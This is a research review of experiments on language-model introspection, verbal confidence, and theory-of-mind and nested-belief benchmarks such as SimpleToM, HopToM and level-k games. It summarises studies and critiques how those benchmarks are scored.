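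Post-training also seems to make models deny what they detect. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

The evidence on smaller models depends on how researchers ask the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that insertions made small models more likely to say "yes" to any question, which fully explained their apparent ability to detect the insertions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead asked three models with 4 to 12 billion weights which of ten positions contained the insertion. A tendency to say "yes" can't help a model choose the right position, and all three did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

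Singh and colleagues question what the larger models detect. They added trials that altered the prompt, with a line such as "You are obsessed with bread", but not the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as inserted thoughts. The models still failed to separate the two cases when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text, so the mistake wasn't just due to the lack of a suitable answer. They may be detecting that something is unusual without any sense of where it came from. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models can't introspect, since a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them.

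Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested something closer to a belief than an inserted concept such as bread. They gave models false evidence, for example that Rome is the capital of France, measured how strongly the activations favoured the known answer and the false one, and asked the models to classify these strengths. Llama 3 70B classified the strength of the known answer correctly 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that received only representations of names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the network had processed them in context. It was right 50% of the time, so the model could have done as well from the names alone, without examining its beliefs.

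### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

When a model gives a confidence of 80%, it might compute the number at that moment or retrieve an assessment it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request, because the request comes later.

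Those activations nevertheless affected the rating. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question on which the model had been unsure, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Replacing them with activations from another confident answer didn't lower it. The effect also peaked in earlier layers at the line break than at the last token before the rating, as expected if the model stores an assessment and retrieves it later.

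To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues stopped that last token from drawing on particular parts of the text. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed it in about 21%. The effect is modest, so the model probably has other routes too. The researchers found similar storage in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

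The stored assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Altering the activations just before the answer began did not change the stated confidence. The model therefore seems to assess the finished answer rather than recall how uncertain it was when choosing it. It might assess someone else's answer in the same way.

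Stated confidence can also diverge from the information about correctness in a model's activations. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, then compared their directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing activations along a confidence direction changed what the model said, so that direction plays a causal role.

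This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because two directions picked at random among thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and probes with such directions can still give correlated readings. A second comparison used the average differences between high and low confidence and between high and low accuracy. The similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. Working on a problem may therefore interfere with a model's ability to judge its chances of solving it, at least in models of this size.

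*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554 (chance is 0.5), while a probe on its activations reached 0.805. Training the model to state the share of its ten attempts at each question that were right raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.774. Training with the same targets assigned to the wrong questions left it at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come only from learning a new way to write percentages. This result was exploratory. The preregistered version failed, having excluded questions the model usually got wrong, which left almost no examples of low confidence.

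*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that confidence training sharpened a structure already present in the model and left most of its internal representations unchanged. In the final layer, right and wrong answers both led to high confidence ratings before training, but many wrong answers led to low ratings afterwards.

### Habits of speech or an internal signal

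A model's confidence ratings may reproduce the confidence that people usually express in similar texts. Gemma 3 4B's almost constant ratings fit this explanation well. The ratings may instead depend on an internal signal about the model's answer. The replacement experiment favours this second explanation for Gemma 3 27B, because the rating changed while the text stayed the same. But that signal could itself represent how confidently a person would speak about such an answer, rather than the model's own chance of being right.

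To tell whether a model's stated confidence imitates human confidence or reflects its own knowledge, researchers need questions on which the two would differ. They could train two copies of a model on documents about the same 1,000 invented towns, but include the founding dates of a different 500 towns for each copy. Before answering, each copy would estimate the probability that it knows each town's date. If the copies only imitate human confidence, they should give about the same estimate for any given town. If they draw on their own knowledge, each should be more confident about the dates it has learned. Both copies would have read about every town, so familiarity with the names wouldn't explain this difference.

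A third model, trained on one copy's record of right and wrong answers, should also be worse than that copy at predicting the copy's successes on new towns. That would establish privileged access, but it wouldn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter standard, because a copy might just try to recall the date and report how well the attempt went. To meet it, researchers would need to find a separate internal process that represents the model's knowledge, and show that disabling it removes the accurate self-reports but leaves the answers about the towns intact.

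## Whether models track what other agents believe

Models also need beliefs about what other people believe, and must keep these separate from the facts. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to agents and use these to predict the agents' behaviour. Tests of this ability work best with false beliefs, because anyone can predict a true belief just by stating the facts.

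### The wine in the garage

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand what other people believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for adults and language models. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back, he should still think the wine is in the garage.

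A model might answer "garage" only because the story mentions the wine there first. The experimenter therefore needs a second version, in which David is present when Marta moves the wine and should think it is in the fridge. A model that always names the original place gets only the first version right, and one that always names the real place gets only the second right, so either would score 50% across the pair. Asking where the wine is now and where David put it also helps, because a model that gets these questions wrong may have lost track of the wine rather than of David's belief.

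Trott and colleagues mention each place twice in every story, and vary which one comes first and which comes last. Some versions end with "David thinks the wine is in the" and others with "David looks for the wine in the". Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the level of a nine-year-old. The models' training data might have included similar tasks, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. With stricter controls, GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do.

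Tomer Ullman replied the same year by testing small changes to the stories. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that the character believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original tasks but still attributed false beliefs to characters in the altered ones. Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind.

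In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language. Critics objected that GPT-4's training data probably included many of these tests. Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote new questions to avoid this problem, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on them.

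Ullman's examples were strong evidence that passing the standard task isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't represent beliefs, because a model could also fail by misunderstanding what the character can see. To solve the altered task, a model has to work out first that a transparent bag lets the character see the popcorn, and then that seeing it changes her belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 analysis by Pi and colleagues, who found that many errors came from the first step. Many of the errors disappeared when they spelled out what the character could see.

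Models have improved a good deal since then. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning models do better on such tests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports scores from a test that asks about the same belief in several ways and gives credit only if every answer is right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, but people scored 87.5.

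The newer models still made more errors when listing everyone who could answer a question than when choosing between two descriptions of a character's belief. People did about equally well on every form of question. Changing the question detects the same weakness that Ullman's test detects by changing the story. A model that works out who knows what should be able to use that information as well in a list as in a choice between two options.

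### What word statistics can explain

Children often hear people talk about what others think and know, and some psychologists believe this helps them learn to reason about beliefs. Researchers can use language models to estimate how much a learner could pick up from text alone. Trott and colleagues gave their 192 passages to 41 open-weight models and counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct place a higher probability than the other place as the next word.

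In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities clearly depended on whether the character had seen the move, and always in the right direction. The average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. The 613 people who each read one passage were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but models with around 70 billion weights, which the researchers tested separately, reached at most 73.4%.

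Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's word probabilities. For every model, the predictions improved when the researchers added whether the character had seen the move. The probabilities therefore didn't fully capture how people responded to the character's knowledge.

Word statistics better explained a smaller effect. People chose the original place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", whether or not David had seen the move. English speakers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful, so the word may hint that David is wrong. Models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effect sizes.

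These results are a lower bound on what models can learn from text, because the experiment included none of the strongest closed models and required models to complete the sentence without reasoning first. A question format that suited the post-trained models raised their average accuracy only from 59.4% to 62%, so prompt wording doesn't explain most of the gap.

### A false belief of the user's own

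In a conversation with a chatbot, the person with the false belief is often the user. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a test in which a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, such as "I believe that vitamin C prevents colds. Do I believe that vitamin C prevents colds?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not vitamin C prevents colds.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o acknowledged the user's belief 98.2% of the time when it was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release, the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

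According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, the newer models in the study were right 95% of the time when a third person held the false belief, compared with 62.6% when the user did. The reasoning is the same in both cases, so these models can usually attribute a false belief to someone. This is evidence against the explanation that models fail this test because they can't attribute a belief they regard as false.

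A habit of correcting users explains the difference better. Developers train chatbots not to endorse falsehoods, and answering "yes" may look like endorsing one. "I believe the shop closes at five" is also mostly a claim about the shop, so a model may treat the user's question as one about vitamin C. DeepSeek R1's score of 14.4% fits this explanation, because a model that was merely confused about beliefs would score higher by chance.

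Researchers could test the explanation by asking the model what the user will do. If it predicts that the user will buy vitamin C to avoid a cold, but still denies that the user believes vitamin C prevents colds, it has attributed the belief and failed to say so. Researchers could also tell the model to report the user's opinion without judging it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are old models, and newer ones could do better or worse if developers have changed how they train chatbots to handle falsehoods.

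The habit would matter even if the model understood the user perfectly. A doctor who asks a patient why she stopped taking her medicine needs to know what she believes about it before correcting her, so a chatbot that helps with the interview has to record her beliefs accurately.

### Mouldy crisps and an opponent who always plays rock

People who know what someone believes normally use that knowledge without being told to. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) tested whether models do too. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask the model whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after telling the model that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories never say what their characters see or think, so the model has to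 infer it. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Scores far below 50% mean that the models made a consistent mistake, judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, although the neighbour has no way of knowing about it in the story.

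Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness raised its scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. The models therefore had the information and could often use it when reminded of it. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference.

The stories may also have misled the models. Writers usually mention mouldy crisps because a character is about to find them, so a model that has learned this pattern could predict that Mary will report the mould. This could explain some of the errors about behaviour but not those about judgment, because by then the model has been told that Mary paid.

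Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for ways to close the gap in three small models. Llama 3.1 8B recognized awareness 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. A small, temporary adjustment to the weights, using a related question and its answer, raised it only to 37.1% alone but to 69.7% with the reminder. Putting the same question and answer in the prompt raised it to 66.0%, but accuracy on judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The model may have copied the example's pattern instead of learning to consider what Mary knew.

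The size of the gap also depends on the test. On another set of stories, OpenToM, Saxena and colleagues found that scores for recognizing an attitude and reasoning from beliefs differed by at most 8.5 percentage points. Scores vary even for the same model and stories. Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on judgment, about twice Saxena's figure.

A model can also fail to use its predictions when it chooses its own actions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict other agents' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth one point, a tie nothing and a loss minus one. They measured functional theory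 of mind by regret:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points actually won) / number of rounds

Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best strategy is to always play paper, which wins one point per round. A player who chooses evenly among the three moves wins nothing on average, so its regret, the shortfall from the best strategy, is 1 point per round. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971, almost the same as for random play. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048.

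Playing the three moves evenly is the standard game-theory solution because no opponent can exploit it. A cautious player might choose it on purpose, but after 50 rounds of rock there is little reason for caution. Giving the model more information didn't fully solve the problem. When Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.238, compared with 0.083 for a simple program that learned from the results of each round.

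A small reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs showed the reverse pattern, with a regret of only 0.074 even though it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. It may have learned which of its own moves won without working out why. Good play therefore doesn't prove that a model represents its opponent's mind, and this model did badly, with a regret of 0.906, once the opponent's moves depended on the model's own moves.

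*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that stronger models have largely overcome this problem in simple games. In one 150-round game, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. A computer played the employer, deciding whether to inspect and adapting to the player's choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371, mainly because it almost always shirked.

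When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 0.556. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this instruction, but its predictions were worse than chance, so its gain can't have come from predicting the employer correctly. The instruction may have helped by making the model vary its choices, since a player who always does the same thing is easy to exploit.

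The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players faced three computer opponents of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its scores improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. The researchers had relabelled the moves J, Q and Z, so habits from the usual game were less likely to help.

GPT-5 could thus outplay people in games and still misjudge what Mary believes in more than half of the stories. In a game, the prompt makes it obvious that the opponent's choices matter, and the model gets feedback after each round on whether its approach is working. Nothing in the story about the crisps draws attention to Mary's ignorance until someone asks about it. This explanation also fits the effect of reminders, though nobody has tested it on the same model by adding feedback to the stories.

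### Looking up who put what where

A model's correct answers about what other agents believe don't show how it reached them. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, object that the usual tests never check whether an AI has a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside models, mainly Llama 3 70B, for the process that produces the answers.

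Their stories have a simple form. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and both containers are opaque. If someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is coffee. If someone asks what Bob believes it contains, the answer is "unknown". The researchers propose that the model finds Carla's belief in four steps:

1. As it reads, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
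2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the activations at the word "coffee", next to the drink's own marker. This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their markers to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies at "coffee" and bring back the marker "second drink".
4. The model uses that marker to look back again, this time for the word itself, and answers "coffee".

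Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. It is like finding a book's shelf number in a library catalogue and then going to the shelf.

To test the last two steps, they ran the model on a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink in the story. They copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the word had already reached the last token by then. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories.

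The wrong answer, "beer", is the best evidence for the proposal. If those layers had held the word "tea", the model would have output "tea", and if they had held nothing relevant, its output would have remained "coffee". If they held the marker "first drink", that marker would lead to "beer" in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 stories.

Other interventions tested the earlier steps. When the researchers replaced the activations at the two drinks in layers 33 to 38 with those from a story told in the opposite order, the model chose the other drink. Replacing the activations at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 also made it choose the other drink, but only if the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of each marker changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same.

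The model uses a further step to handle what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, Bob should also believe the cup contains coffee. The model seems to create a marker for this added sentence and use it later to retrieve information about Carla. In layers 10 to 23, copying the sentence's activations from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In later layers, the researchers had to change the question's activations too to get the same effect. They could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves at this step.

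The interventions show that the model uses the structure of the story instead of picking a drink that often appears near a name. However, most of the process would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't about belief. The visibility step is more specific to theory of mind, because it makes the answer depend on what a character could have seen. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B, and in a different set of stories. They examined only stories that the models answered correctly, so the results don't explain why the models fail on others.

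Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used probes to look for representations of other agents' beliefs in models of different sizes and at different stages of training. A probe might succeed by memorizing its training examples or by detecting something correlated with the belief, so they added control tasks. In a typical control task, the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those just as well, its success on beliefs is weak evidence that the model represents them.

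The probes found structured representations that such coincidences couldn't explain, and these were much better in larger and fine-tuned models. But changes to the prompt disrupted the representations, so a probe trained on one wording could give a misleading picture of what the model represents under another. Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected some of the models' wrong answers about beliefs by editing their activations, which means those models were already capable of giving the right answer, even though the original prompt hadn't led them to it.

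## Nested beliefs: what one agent thinks another thinks

Researchers call each layer of a nested belief an order. In the story about the wine, "David thinks the wine is in the garage" describes a first-order belief, and "Marta thinks that David thinks the wine is in the garage" describes a second-order one. Each further "thinks that" adds one order.

People need nested beliefs when their best action depends on what others will do. Two friends may both know that a café is open and still stay home because each doubts that the other knows. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) credits Ariel Rubinstein (1989) with the point that even very precise private information may not be enough for people to coordinate. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example from a card game, in which one player's hint to a second lets a third infer that her own card is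 a 1. The hint is a good move only if the first player knows that the third will make this inference.

A liar has to predict what listeners will believe and whether they expect a lie. In a negotiation, the price a seller should ask depends partly on what she thinks the buyer thinks she would accept. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) cite simulations in which agents that reasoned at higher orders cooperated and negotiated better.

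### From near zero to near human

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of higher-order beliefs. In each story, five characters enter a room, take turns moving an object or leaving it in place, and go out. In half of the stories, some characters then make false claims about where things are. The questions run from order zero ("Where is the pear really?") to order four. GPT-4 answered about 59% correctly. A stricter score counts an answer only if the model also got all the lower-order questions about the same story right. By that measure, models' scores fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four.

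Newer models do much better on the same test. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Perspective* that GPT-5.4 answered 71% of fourth-order questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. It got every question right with their method, in which the model works out the story as the first character in the question would see it, then how the second character would see that version, and so on.

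Street and colleagues reported near-human results for GPT-4, a much older model. They wrote seven stories about topics such as infidelity and rivalry at work, with 70 true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states. GPT-4 was right 89% of the time and people 90%. On the most deeply nested statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers call these statements sixth-order because they also count the person answering, so the statements are at most fifth-order on the usual scale.

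The human score measures group performance. Each participant judged one statement, and the researchers counted the human answer as correct if the majority was right. A majority is usually more reliable than a typical member, so the comparison, if anything, disadvantaged GPT-4.

### One cake, two versions

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) identified a flaw in tests like these. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers of belief. But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is wherever the cake went, and a model that ignored three of the names would still get it right.

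They therefore define the effective order of a question. Take the question one layer at a time, starting from the outside: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each of these shorter questions, find the latest event that settles it, and call these events *s*₁ to *s*ₖ. Then

effective order = number of different events among *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ

A question with four layers has full effective order if four different events settle them.

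This invented story shows the calculation. Amy puts a cake in a box, then moves it to a tin, a drawer, and finally a cupboard. In one version, Ben, Carol and Dan watch the whole time. In the other, Dan leaves after the cake goes into the box, Carol after it moves to the tin, and Ben after it moves to the drawer. Everyone still in the room sees each person leave.

| Where is the cake, according to… | Everyone stays | They leave one by one |
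|---|---|---|
| Amy | 4th event: cupboard | 4th event: cupboard |
| Amy's view of Ben | 4th event: cupboard | 3rd event: drawer |
| Amy's view of Ben's view of Carol | 4th event: cupboard | 2nd event: tin |
| Amy's view of Ben's view of Carol's view of Dan | 4th event: cupboard | 1st event: box |
| **Effective order** | **1** | **4** |

Even the second version has a shortcut. Dan thinks the cake is in the box, so a model could answer correctly by considering only Dan's belief. Changing the ending blocks this shortcut: Dan looks through the window, unseen, and spots the cake in the cupboard. The right answer is still the box, because Amy doesn't know that he looked, but Dan now believes the cake is in the cupboard. Effective order doesn't detect such coincidences, so You and colleagues check for them separately.

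### Three earlier tests

They then calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three existing tests, all of which use computer-generated stories.

| Test | Highest order | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (2019) | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM (2025) | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM (2023) | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

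Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four different events to answer. The rest lose layers of belief, mostly because one event determines what several characters think, such as when they all watch the same object. Other layers drop out because nobody moves the object between one character leaving and the next. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

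Hi-ToM also has errors in its answer key. Each question appears in two formats, and for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different "correct" answers. If both copies count, a model that gives them the same answer can score at most (462 + 138/2)/600, or 88.5%. Lei and colleagues report perfect scores on a selection of 400 tasks, which presumably avoided most of these conflicts.

Street and colleagues' statements have the same weakness. None has an effective order above three, even those above the third level. In some cases the story states the nested belief outright, so a reader only has to find the sentence. GPT-4's high score is therefore good evidence that it understood the stories but weak evidence that it could keep four or five perspectives separate.

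### HopToM

To build a new test called HopToM, You and colleagues decided who would see and know what before writing each story. The test has 1,000 questions with full effective order, 200 at each order from one to five. When four models answered without reasoning first, their average score fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best but still fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 14.5% and 17.0% at fourth order.

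In Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, 75% of the wrong answers at fourth order were right answers to a shorter version of the question. In the story about the cake, this would be like stopping at Carol and answering "tin". When the researchers blocked the model from using the paragraph that settled the shorter question, its wrong answer usually became much less probable. Blocking the paragraph that settled the full question had almost no effect, so the model had relied on evidence for the shorter question.

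The researchers also developed HopTrace, a method in which a model reads the story once and records, for each event, who saw it and who knew that those people saw it. An ordinary program then searches the records for the latest event that determines the answer. The table shows average accuracy for the same four models.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
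| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

The direct answers include questions about stories written as dialogue, and the other two rows cover only ordinary prose.

HopTrace's scores measure how well a model records events, because the program does the nested reasoning. The program applies the same rule that defines the right answers, so, as expected, it got 100% on a sample of questions when the researchers gave it correct records. The results were more informative when the models searched their own records. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to about 30%. The two stronger models can therefore follow the rule once the events are recorded.

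### How much the low scores prove

Current models can often handle fourth-order beliefs when their extended reasoning is switched on. Without HopTrace, the four models then averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Much of the difficulty behind the 20.0% score came from having to answer at once. HopTrace raised the reasoning models' scores further, to 83.2% and 85.8%, so a better procedure could prevent some of the errors they made without it.

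The answer format matters even more for Claude Opus 5.5. You et al. turned the questions into multiple choice, with seven options that could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter questions. Claude's accuracy on the full-order questions rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. Part of Claude's gain probably came from eliminating wrong options. But to choose correctly among seven options that often, it must be able to work out a good deal about who believes what, so its low score on open questions understates its ability.

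The fifth-order scores may be too high. In HopToM, as in the story about the cake, deeper layers of belief depend on earlier events, so a model that just names one of the first places in the story will sometimes be right. This could explain why GPT-6 Sol did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth.

People found the questions hard too. Twenty participants answered questions about three of the stories, and at the top two orders they were right in only 11 of 120 cases, or about 9%. They couldn't reread the stories, whereas the models had the full text in their contexts, so the figures don't show that models are better than people at this. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) found that people's understanding was worse at the third to fifth levels of nesting than at the first two, and that overall performance was related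 to working memory. Memory can't fully explain the 9%, though, because at fourth order the same twenty participants scored 41.7% on questions that allowed a shortcut and 6.7% on those that didn't.

### Ten levels of strategy

In a game, a player has to use nested beliefs without anyone asking about them. Economists use a model called level-*k* to describe how deeply players reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

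In the best-known example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks 15. People's first guesses cluster near 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which leading models guessed about 18. That is a poor guess against people, since two-thirds of 37 is about 25, even though it looks like deeper reasoning. The game is famous, so a model may have learned how to play it from its training data. Teo's own experiments, on older Qwen 2.5 models, suggest that these models recall a standard way to play each kind of game. When Teo told them that a round of a cooperation game was the last, they didn't stop contributing.

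Some games can't reveal a player's level because different levels make the same move. Suppose two players each claim some of ten coins and get nothing if their claims exceed ten. If level 0 claims six, level 1's best reply is four, and level 2's best reply to four is six, the same claim as level 0. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses four games in which each level makes a different move, at least up to level 9. In one, two players each ask for 50 to 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two points less than the other gets a bonus of 24 points, and one who asks for exactly one point less gets a bonus of 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to level 10, which asks for 50.

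When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right move between 71% and 93% of the time in each game, averaged over levels 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 41% to 54%, but nearly all its errors were one level off. These scores are much higher than those on HopToM, probably because a model can reach level 10 by repeating one calculation ten times, without remembering who saw what.

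The models did worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Accuracy stayed above 80% in the game with the bonus of 24, but fell to 10–18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. All four models were more accurate when their reasoning explicitly mentioned what the opponent thought the model would choose.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar added random noise to the past moves but counted only the best reply to a noiseless opponent as correct. In the game with the bonus, an opponent whose usual request is 52 makes that request only about 76% of the time under their formula. A reply of 50 then earns 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68 points on average, while a request for 70 always earns 70. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 such trials, and all 64 were scored as errors.

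The scoring is even less accurate in the bargaining game. Each player asks for 1 to 20 points, and both get what they ask for if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, whoever asked for less gets 80% of their request and the other gets nothing. Against a noisy level-1 opponent, the request scored as correct, 18, earns about 5.9 points on average, while a request of 15 earns about 10.5. The low scores in this game are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood their opponents.

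### Werewolves and a Jester

Werewolf seems like a natural test of nested beliefs, because the werewolves have to manage what the villagers think of them. Google ranks models by their results in the game, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led its table in January 2026. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Google credits the two models with noticing when a player's votes contradict their public claims. However, a player can do this by comparing the votes with the claims, without considering what anyone believes.

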